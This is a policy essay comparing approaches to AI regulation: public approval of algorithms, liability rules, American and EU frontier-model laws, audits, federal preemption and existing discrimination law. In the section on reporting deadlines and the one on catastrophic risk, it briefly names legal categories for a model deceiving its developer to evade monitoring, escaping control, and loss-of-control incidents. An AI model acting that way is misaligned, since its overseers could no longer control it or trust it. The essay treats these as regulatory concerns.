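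In the first stage, the agency asks whether the use crosses a *red line*, meaning that it is unacceptable however accurate the software becomes. Green's examples are facial recognition and predictive policing. A fraud score for benefits isn't among them, so the agency then considers how much *discretion* the decision needs and how *trustworthy* the algorithm is. Green defines discretion as judgment about an individual case that nobody could write down as a rule in advance. He considers an algorithm trustworthy if it gives reliable advice, has passed tests for accuracy and fairness on the task at hand, and is open to inspection, including its code and training data. The tests should be stricter when the stakes are higher.

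| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide; the algorithm may assist if research shows a benefit |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide; the algorithm may assist if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Choosing which claims to check further is almost purely a prediction task. Judging whether a family misreported its income on purpose, or whether a suspension would get it evicted, takes a good deal of discretion. The tool may also be less trustworthy than the figures used to sell it suggest. It was trained on cases in which investigators found fraud, so if they used to concentrate on a few neighbourhoods, its predictions partly reflect where they looked. If the agency found that problem, only people would decide on suspensions under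 Green's table.

If the tool passes, the agency still has to show that staff make better decisions with it. Green wants this tested in laboratory experiments, first with ordinary people, because those studies are quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the software. The county could give caseworkers old claims with known outcomes and show them the score for only half. If the scores led them to suspend more honest claimants without finding more fraud, the agency would have no case for buying the tool. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring how staff use the scores once the tool is in use, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

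In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council discusses the department's report at an open meeting and then votes. For state and federal agencies, Green would adapt the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, and explains how the final rule addresses them.

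The county council would have to decide whether finding 280 fraudulent claims justifies cutting off 1,720 honest households. It could not settle that question by testing the system's accuracy. The council might reject the suspensions and later approve a narrower plan in which a high score only leads to a request for documents. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment does not include such a vote.

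Approval in advance also makes it easier to hold the agency's leaders accountable later. They will have put their reasons on record, so when the tool harms someone, the council can ask why they bought it. Green expects this to make it harder for the leaders to blame the caseworker who failed to spot the mistake.

The procedure would be slow. Fraud would continue during a year of experiments and hearings, and the company might release two new versions before the vote. Green would require the procedure only for high-stakes uses, and a year's delay is tolerable for a tool that an agency may keep for a decade. The county would still have to decide which updates need another vote.

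Capture is a more serious worry, because the company and the agency can send paid staff to every hearing, while few claimants have time to attend. Green concedes that getting the public properly involved "remains an open challenge", and he observes that American cities banned facial recognition only after concerted local campaigns. Even a well-attended hearing might go badly for claimants, because most residents don't receive housing benefit and may not mind wrongful suspensions that don't affect them. Red lines and equality law protect minorities from that kind of majority, provided the council can't vote to remove those protections. Public approval therefore works better alongside individual rights than in place of them.

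### Bans, appeals and a voice for workers

Green's procedure covers only public bodies, so the logistics firm that rejected Inés wouldn't need a council's permission. American unions would rely on collective bargaining instead. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions with nearly 15 million workers, published its principles in October 2025. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that employers negotiate with workers before introducing AI and tell them what data the company collects. Employees could use their professional judgment to override an AI system without fear of retaliation. A human would review automated decisions, and workers could appeal those on hiring, firing, pay, scheduling and discipline.

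The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body from the federation, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration and added a supplemental statement. The federation did not sign. In the statement, the institute supports the declaration's spirit, calls work "an essential element of human dignity", and rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. It also says workers must have a say in when and how employers use the technology.

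Most American workers have no union to bargain for them, and a union at the logistics firm would represent its current staff before applicants. The right to appeal would help Inés more. It also avoids part of Green's criticism of human review, because a person who hears an appeal learns something new, such as why Inés was out of work, while the recruiter had only a CV and a score. But the right is worth little without a duty to tell applicants about the software.

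Many rights groups think some uses of AI should be banned outright. Before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, 62 civil society organisations called for red lines on biometric mass surveillance, predictive policing, social scoring, AI in border control and risk scores in criminal justice. According to Green, the proposal banned some uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, but allowed most of the others as "high-risk". In California, state senator Jerry McNerney introduced a bill that would have barred employers from using tools that predict workers' behaviour, emotions or personality, and required human review of certain decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

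The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes an opponent of such proposals, Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who argues that progress often comes from "worker-replacing technologies", such as those that replaced lift operators. This is a reasonable argument against protecting every job from automation, but it has little bearing on software that guesses an employee's mood, because that software doesn't replace workers.

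### Making companies pay

Campaigners for public control also want companies to pay for harm, because companies could otherwise use official approval to avoid liability. When witnesses at a US Senate hearing in 2023 proposed licences for AI developers, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, feared that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise". In The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, she predicted that companies would point to their licence and carry on without facing "any real liability when these systems go wrong".

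How much companies should pay depends on the type of liability. Under a negligence rule, the victim must prove that the company was careless. Under *strict liability*, the company pays for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Many legal scholars favour strict liability for AI because victims can rarely see enough of a system to prove carelessness or a defect. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) thinks the standard theory is biased towards strict liability, and he objects because of the cost of insurance. If insurers can't estimate a risk, they will refuse to cover it or charge a lot, and customers will bear part of the cost.

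The policy writer Dean Ball has a broader worry, which he sets out in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He argues that software has driven American growth for two decades and that lawsuits could bring that growth to "a dramatic halt". He has a point, because a developer pays for the harm its product does but can't charge for all of the good. If a free medical chatbot helps 10,000 people and injures five, the company may withdraw it even though the public would be worse off. Carmakers and drug companies face similar incentives and still bring out new products, though often at higher prices.

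Weil (2025) defends liability in *The Case for AI Liability*, arguing that a federal moratorium on state AI rules would replace emerging forms of accountability with a "regulatory vacuum". Weil is responding to Kevin Frazier, who supported a moratorium because he feared that differing liability laws would stifle innovation and hurt small developers.

A model bill from July 2026 tries to address the concern about small developers by limiting who would be liable. Under Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), strict liability would apply only to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only for catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Start-ups that build on such a model would be exempt, as would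 deployers and universities. A developer couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the model "acted on its own" or by making its customers agree to pay the damages.

But a company that causes a catastrophe may be unable to pay for it, and Shavell's argument for setting safety rules in advance is strongest in such cases. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls liability alone inadequate for frontier AI and "in certain respects perverse", because society relies on developers to discover the risks. A company may look less hard for dangers if what it finds could later help people sue it. Strict liability weakens this incentive to avoid looking, since the company would owe the money whatever it knew. Criminal penalties for executives could strengthen it again if guilt depended on what they knew. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to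 make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks beforehand.

The bill's narrow scope is the best answer to Ball, but it also means the bill would not help most of the people the unions and rights groups have in mind. A wrongly suspended benefit payment or a lost job falls far below the threshold, and the companies that sold or used the software would usually be exempt anyway. Inés and the 1,720 households would still have to rely on existing negligence, product liability and discrimination laws, since the bill leaves those claims in place.

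## The case for disclosure and outside checks on the largest developers

The Future of Life Institute's liability bill would make developers pay after a catastrophe. Other reformers want the government to learn of the danger beforehand. They expect the worst accidents and misuse to come from the most capable general-purpose models, and they believe only the companies that train these models know what the models can do. They want the law to require those companies to disclose what they know and let outsiders check it.

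### What only the developer knows

A developer's staff work with a new model for months before anyone else can use it, and they may discover that it can break into well-defended computer networks or talk a beginner through the hard parts of making a pathogen. Customers don't see their tests, and neither does a regulator who has no right to ask for them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), who draw on liability rules in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software, argue that this secrecy makes it hard to verify safety claims and to establish who is liable when something goes wrong. People who would rather rely on lawsuits therefore have a reason to want disclosure too.

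Some risks arise before a company sells anything. Someone could steal the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and run a copy without the safeguards. Developers also use unreleased models in their own work, where no customer would notice a failure. Rules about hiring tools or medical devices don't address either risk.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a familiar debate over whether to regulate AI models or the ways people use them. Those who would regulate uses want developers to be free to experiment without licences and many technical standards. The other side replies that rules for models put the burden on developers and leave everyone else free to use AI. Carnegie adds that rules on uses can be just as onerous, and often more so. That seems right, since the EU's duties for hiring tools will affect every employer that buys one, while only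 a handful of companies train the largest models.

Many of those companies already publish safety policies. The New York State Legislature acknowledges this in the findings of its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, but adds that not all developers provide information that is "consistent and sufficient". A company can also abandon a voluntary policy when a rival gets ahead. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

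Some supporters also point out that developers are asking for regulation. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, says industries rarely do this and thinks it should end the debate about whether government needs to act. But companies may welcome a law once it has become mild enough. 張 (2026) reports in a Taiwanese news article, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year, then declared their support a month after the governor signed it. The original bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The companies' support is therefore mainly evidence that they find the final version acceptable.

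### Three state laws and the EU's rules for models

California acted first, with the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York and Illinois followed, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template. The laws apply to *frontier developers*, companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall only on *large* frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

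The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, with the strictest rules for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In July 2025, independent experts completed a Code of Practice that explains how companies can comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the Code came out, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

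| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models; safety duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| **Published safety framework** | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, from January 2028 | Under the Code, framework goes to the AI Office; public summary where needed |
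| **Reporting deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Staff who handle safety risks; anonymous internal channel at large developers | None in the Act | Similar to California | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act |
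| **Audit** | None | None | Yearly and independent, from January 2028 | No yearly audit; Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new state office for registration | Attorney general; the state emergency agency for registration | European Commission |

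The state laws center on a safety framework, in which a large developer explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" these matters, while Illinois asks only how it "approaches" them. The company must then follow its framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't.

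This gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer commits in its framework to having outside biologists test every new model before release, while a rival commits only to "consider external input where appropriate". If both skip the biologists, only the first has broken the law. Publication limits the problem somewhat, because journalists and customers can compare the two documents and ask why the second is so vague. But that pressure is only reputational, and the attorney general still has nothing to enforce against the rival.

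The fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would risk at most $3 million for a repeat violation in New York and up to $600 million for a violation in the EU. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalties in the New York and Illinois laws apply only to large ones. A laboratory with billions from investors but little revenue could therefore train an extremely capable model and face no fine under either law for hiding an accident. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the legislature narrowed the group by switching to revenue.

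Pozza, Scott and White call the 72-hour reporting deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But the deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident", which is defined narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service steals a company's weights, the company may therefore not have to report the theft to New York until somebody is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

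European law has a similar gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a serious incident by what goes wrong with an AI *system*, which suits a medical device better than a frontier model. An incident that causes no physical damage may not have to be reported. The Commission has tried to fix this in its guidelines, which treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code has similar wording. But guidelines don't bind the courts, so a company that refused to report a theft could argue that the Act didn't require it to.

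### New York builds its regulator

Disclosure also needs what Bovens calls a forum. In the Just Security article *AI Needs an Accountability Architecture*, Karoum (2026) warns that AI is outpacing the institutions meant to govern it and proposes a seven-step plan for governing frontier AI. New York is now setting up two such institutions.

The first is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, inside the state's Department of Financial Services. It opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The developer lists its names, its addresses and three contacts for officials, and a privately held company also lists everyone who owns at least 5% of it. Every developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner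 if the facts change, and pay a share of the office's costs. DIGIT publishes the list of registered companies.

The Act doesn't let DIGIT refuse to register a developer, so registration isn't a licence. This will disappoint people who want the public to be able to forbid a model, but it also means a company that is sued can't plausibly present its registration as official approval. The Act leaves existing legal duties and remedies in place, although it lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

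A company that fails to register owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a thousandth of the revenue of any company required to register. The contact details and fees are more useful to the state than the threat of this fine, because officials will know whom to call after an incident and the companies will fund the office that oversees them.

The second institution is the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, which Attorney General Letitia James announced on 17 November. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help other investigators in her office, and develop policy proposals. DIGIT will receive the incident reports and can fine companies over registration and unpaid fees, but only the attorney general can sue a large developer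 for hiding an incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework. The two offices will therefore have to share information promptly, though the Act requires DIGIT only to consider passing reports on.

Both are still hiring. DIGIT's deputy head, Marc Gilman, whose appointment the governor announced in September, was its first full-time employee, according to 張. The state plans to get technical help from a new research centre at Binghamton University. The centre has $55 million in funding, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It is supposed to bring together more than 80 researchers, evaluate advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. New York may thus get some of the outside checking that legislators took out of the bill. But the Act doesn't require developers to let the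 centre test their models, so the centre may depend on their cooperation unless DIGIT can use its rule-making power to require more of them.

The public will see much less than regulators will. Incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, and DIGIT's yearly report, which starts in 2028, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about them. Secrecy makes sense until the company fixes a security hole, but it is harder to defend afterwards, because a hospital choosing between two models would want to know which one was involved in the incident.

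### How the Illinois audit works

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent yearly audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the Senate passed, sets out the audit procedure.

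Suppose the developer whose framework promised tests by outside biologists releases a model in March 2028 without those tests. By then it must have published its framework, and from 2028 it must hire an auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. The state doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones, so in the first years it may be unclear which auditors are competent.

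The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the law on frameworks and disclosure. That includes following its own framework, so she should find problems like the missing biologists. She is not asked to judge whether the framework is any good. If the framework allowed the company to release a model that gave substantial help with a bioweapon, and the company followed it fully, she could write a favourable report.

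The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published. The company can require her to read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets or security. The bill doesn't mention testing the model, so an auditor who wanted to run tests would have to persuade the company that access to the model counts as necessary material.

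The auditor must state in her report whether the company has "substantially complied", describe each material deviation and the reason for it, and recommend improvements. She also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have any real power. She describes her methods, discloses conflicts of interest and signs the report. This is more useful than a pass mark because readers can see what she examined.

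Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Even when officials ask for the report, the company may give them a redacted version. This is a serious weakness because, although the public can do without the details of a security system, the attorney general can hardly judge whether a deviation was dangerous if its description is blacked out.

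In the example, the redacted report should still show that the company skipped a test it had promised. The attorney general could then sue for up to $1 million. Nobody else can sue under the Act, though people harmed by the model keep any claims they have under other laws.

Outside audits appeal to people who disagree about much else. Dean Ball and Gabriel Weil take opposite sides on liability for AI companies, yet both co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), on how third parties could rigorously assess the leading companies' safety and security practices. The evidence on whether such audits find what companies would rather hide comes from other industries.

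### Checks before release

A yearly audit may come too late. The model in the example could be on sale for most of a year before the auditor noticed the missing test, and by then the developer might have replaced it with a stronger one. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) therefore proposes that the law require government testing of the most advanced models before release. Independent assessors and the companies' own evaluators would also test models, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows.

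Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police one another under a federal agency's supervision. Baird would start sooner by requiring independent reviewers to work inside the companies.

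An industry body could probably hire better testers than a state office can, because the companies have the money and the expertise. But its members would have to tell one another to delay products worth billions, knowing that the others would later judge their own models. Federal supervision keeps the brokers' body honest to some extent. Nobody has that role for AI models, since Congress has passed no general law on private AI systems and some federal politicians would rather block the states' laws than add to them. Without a public authority above it, the body would be closer to a trade association that runs tests than to a regulator. Microsoft's plan avoids this problem, provided the government can recruit people who understand the tests.

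### Catastrophes and rejected job applicants

None of these laws would have helped Inés much. The company that built her screening tool has never trained a model with 10²⁶ operations and probably earns far less than $500 million a year. The logistics firm and the county with the fraud score don't develop models at all. The maker of the underlying language model may well be covered, but its main duties concern *catastrophic risk*. In New York and Illinois this means the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

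Discrimination doesn't meet this definition, however many people it affects. If a model gave unfairly low scores to a million carers and they lost jobs and income as a result, the harm still wouldn't count. MS Law Group (2026) notes that the Illinois law isn't a typical AI bill about bias or consumer disclosures. Critics from unions and civil rights groups think this priority is misplaced, because people are losing jobs and benefits to faulty software now, while nobody has yet died in an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon.

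Supporters can answer that the size of a disaster matters as well as its likelihood. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, the average toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and a law that reduced the chance by a tenth would save an average of 100 lives a year. Nobody knows whether the true chance is anywhere near 1 in 1,000. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say clearly how great the risk of catastrophic harm was, as 張 reports. They also wouldn't promise to hold back a model automatically if it hadn't passed independent safety tests. This uncertainty is a good reason to make the companies show their evidence, although a critic will say it means legislators are regulating a danger that even its supposed experts can't estimate.

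The critics' better argument is that a governor who has just signed a famous AI law is under less pressure to sign another. Within weeks of signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed McNerney's bill on workplace software, though he might have vetoed it anyway. But passing one kind of law doesn't have to prevent the other. Illinois's ban on discriminatory uses of AI by employers was already in force when the state passed the audit law.

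The Illinois law does, however, prevent local governments from regulating frontier models, by making that an exclusive power of the state. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the provision broadly, as reserving AI regulation to the state. If Chicago passed an ordinance on hiring tools, a company whose tool ran on a frontier model could argue that the city had no power to regulate it. The city could reasonably reply that the text mentions only frontier models, but it might need years in court to establish this. Since the law doesn't address ordinary harms, it shouldn't make it harder for others to do so.

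Supporters also question the division between future catastrophes and present harms. Many of the chatbots and agents that cause trouble today run on models from the companies these laws cover. Microsoft says that the loss-of-control incidents of the past six months have made "once-hypothetical risks" concrete. Safeguards against the two kinds of harm also overlap. A developer that can stop its agent from attacking a power grid can probably stop it from breaking into a small company's customer records. An employee who reports that managers ignored warnings about one kind of harm may well expose the other kind too.

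This reply works better for agents than for chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his long conversations with ChatGPT. A developer can be covered by all three state laws and still not have to report such a death. The laws define a catastrophe as far more than one death. A single death is enough if the developer has lost control of its model, but a chatbot that gives a teenager harmful advice is usually still under the company's control. Some of a covered company's products may also run on models that the laws don't cover. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations is below the threshold in all three states, however many people use it, but above the EU's.

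European law also requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, so the screening company could learn about the language model's limits before using it to score people. The American laws require less. A developer must publish a new frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use before or when releasing it. If the report for Inés's model ruled out unsupervised hiring decisions, and the recruiter spent eight seconds on each rejection, a lawyer could argue that the decisions were effectively unsupervised.

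Legislators could extend the same method to more ordinary harms. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill by Illinois state representative Daniel Didech, would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow plans for public safety and child protection. Its incident reporting system would cover chatbots and be open to the public. A framework published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University would go further. It would prioritise measures that prevent actual harm over those that reduce one hazard inside a model. It would also give people who neither own nor control a model a role in managing its risks. For a chatbot, they might be child psychiatrists. For a hiring tool, they might be people who know what happens to carers when they look for work.

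## The case for enforcing existing law and adding few new rules

Discrimination law could apply to Inés's case even though the frontier laws don't. It predates applicant-screening software by decades, but an employer that breaks it is liable whether a recruiter or a program chose the candidates. A swindler who uses a chatbot to write his letters still commits fraud, and a hospital that relies carelessly on a faulty program may be negligent. People who favour enforcing existing law conclude that governments should punish harmful conduct, whatever the tool, and leave companies free to develop models.

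Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has made this case to Congress repeatedly. His *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”* (2025) lists the legal tools that already reach AI: rules against unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights laws, product recalls, liability for defective products, and remedies judges have developed over centuries. Officials of both parties accept much of this, and the disagreement is about whether these laws are enough. Under President Biden, the heads of four federal enforcement agencies declared in 2023 that their existing powers covered automated systems, and the attorney general of Massachusetts issued similar advice a year later.

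### Unforeseen uses and fixed costs

A legislator who writes detailed rules for a technology has to guess how people will use it. A language model can summarise a contract, plan a week's meals or score a CV, and its developer can't list every use in advance. A general duty to take reasonable care, or not to discriminate, covers uses nobody imagined when the legislature adopted it. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) contrasts this "try-first" approach with Europe's, which in his view treats entrepreneurs as guilty until they prove themselves innocent.

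The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less hostile to regulation but share the worry about foresight. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that classifying all of hiring as "high-risk" may be a mistake because the tasks involved differ so much. A program that turns scanned CVs into text is fairly harmless compared with one that rejects applicants. The EU's exemption for narrow procedural tasks addresses this problem only for tasks that fit its wording.

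The argument is weaker against rules for a tool like Inés's. Selbst and Venkatasubramanian (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that regulators were applying rules to predictive software in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. It is easy to foresee that a tool that learns from past hires may repeat past biases.

Another concern is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms, which may need the same legal advice as large ones. If compliance costs $200,000, a start-up with $2 million in revenue loses a tenth of it, while a company with $20 billion loses a thousandth of one percent. Thierer quotes the line "Paperwork favors the powerful", and the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* cites the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, as a case in which such costs hit small firms hardest.

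This is a good reason to exempt small companies from some duties, as the American frontier laws largely do with their revenue threshold. It is harder to apply to hiring software, since a tool from a ten-person company can reject as many applicants as one from Microsoft. Lawsuits also have fixed costs. A small company defending itself in a discrimination case could easily spend more on lawyers than it would have on testing and documentation.

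### Conflicting state laws and the federal response

By September 2025, more than 1,000 AI bills were pending in American legislatures, over 130 of them in New York. Thierer expects the bills to produce dozens of definitions of terms such as "high risk" and "consequential decision", so a company could be a "deployer" in one state and an "integrator" in another. Several Democratic governors have voiced similar fears, including Jared Polis of Colorado, who signed a broad AI law and then asked Congress to override it.

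The problem is smaller than the number of bills suggests, because most bills fail. Narayanan and Kapoor count 700 introduced in 2024, of which states passed dozens. Thierer also complains that one or two large states end up setting the rules for the whole country. That would at least give companies a single standard to follow, though voters in the other states would not have chosen it. In opposing testimony that September, Richards said it was historically and empirically unsound to claim that state rules stifle innovation, because the American technology industry grew enormously while states were regulating it. He added that Congress could pass a broad law later, once it knew which state experiments had worked.

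Thierer wants Congress to *preempt* many of these laws, meaning that federal law would override them. Federal agencies would oversee the most capable models, and states could no longer demand bias audits or impact assessments from AI developers. States could still punish harmful uses under their general laws and make their own rules for AI in policing, schools and elections.

Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025 but dropped it. President Trump then tried to discourage state regulation by executive order. The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (11 December 2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Secretary was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband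 fund. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state rules, and told his advisers to draft a law for Congress.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its force depends on judges, money and how easily state politicians are scared off. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. The order also asked the advisers to spare some state laws, including those on child safety and on states' own use of AI. A state could therefore still control how a county buys software to score benefit claims, while a law protecting applicants to private employers might be a target. The only state law the order describes is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Trump said might force models to produce false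 results.

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the bill as preempting state laws on AI development, which would leave more room for laws on AI use. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

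Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. Rijo (2026) says in *Democrats win Congress* that this upended Republican plans for preemption, and Hashim (2026) thinks in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong federal AI legislation is now much more likely. But Trump can veto it, as Londoño (2026) reminds the new majority in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Hashim's highest estimates gave the Democrats 56 senators and 261 representatives, short of the 67 and 290 needed to override a veto if everyone votes. Neither party can therefore enact its preferred law alone, but they could agree to combine federal safety rules for the Democrats with some preemption for the Republicans. Until they do, state AI laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down.

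### Strengthening defences against misuse

People who oppose regulating model development have to address the fear behind the frontier laws, which is that somebody will use a powerful model to attack a power grid or make a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences belong "downstream" of the model, at the places where attackers have to act.

Advocates of this approach use the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee into revealing a password. The criminal may ask a model to summarise the employee's public posts and then to write a friendly, persuasive email. Neither request is harmful in itself, and a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it came from a marketer or a thief. A developer that blocked all such requests would mostly inconvenience marketers. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better because they catch the attack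 itself, whether or not the email was written with AI.

They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. These measures are part of a strategy of *resilience*, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Restricting models could weaken resilience, because a hospital's security staff need models that are good at finding software flaws just as much as attackers do.

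In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor add that restrictions gain little time because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to restrict these models too, then license new releases, and perhaps control what researchers may publish. If any part of this system failed, a society that had relied on it would have few other defences.

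Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have invested far too little in resilience, which is a weak point in their proposal. They also concede that earlier transitions did harm. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Resilience also has to be paid for by every school, water company and small-town hospital, or by taxpayers on their behalf, whereas a rule for frontier developers costs a few rich companies money. A hospital with two IT staff can't repair its systems within a week of a new model's release. A few months' delay would help that hospital if it used the time, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could help defenders in this way. Governments therefore seem to need resilience in any case, but it looks like a poor reason to drop every check on developers.

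Narayanan and Kapoor still want some checks on AI. They think regulators are right to focus on how AI is used, though they make an exception for transparency, and they support incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. They also want many regulators instead of one, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign to stop states from regulating AI. Thierer opposes mandatory bias audits but is open to new federal transparency requirements and narrow liability rules.

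### A discrimination claim, step by step

Suppose Inés applied for the scheduler's job in the United States. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in hiring by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Caring for a parent isn't on the list, so she would have to connect the tool's penalty for carers to her sex.

She could claim that the firm rejected her because she is a woman, but she would have to prove intent, and the firm may not know that its software penalises employment gaps. She would do better to claim *disparate impact*, which doesn't require intent and covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group more than others.

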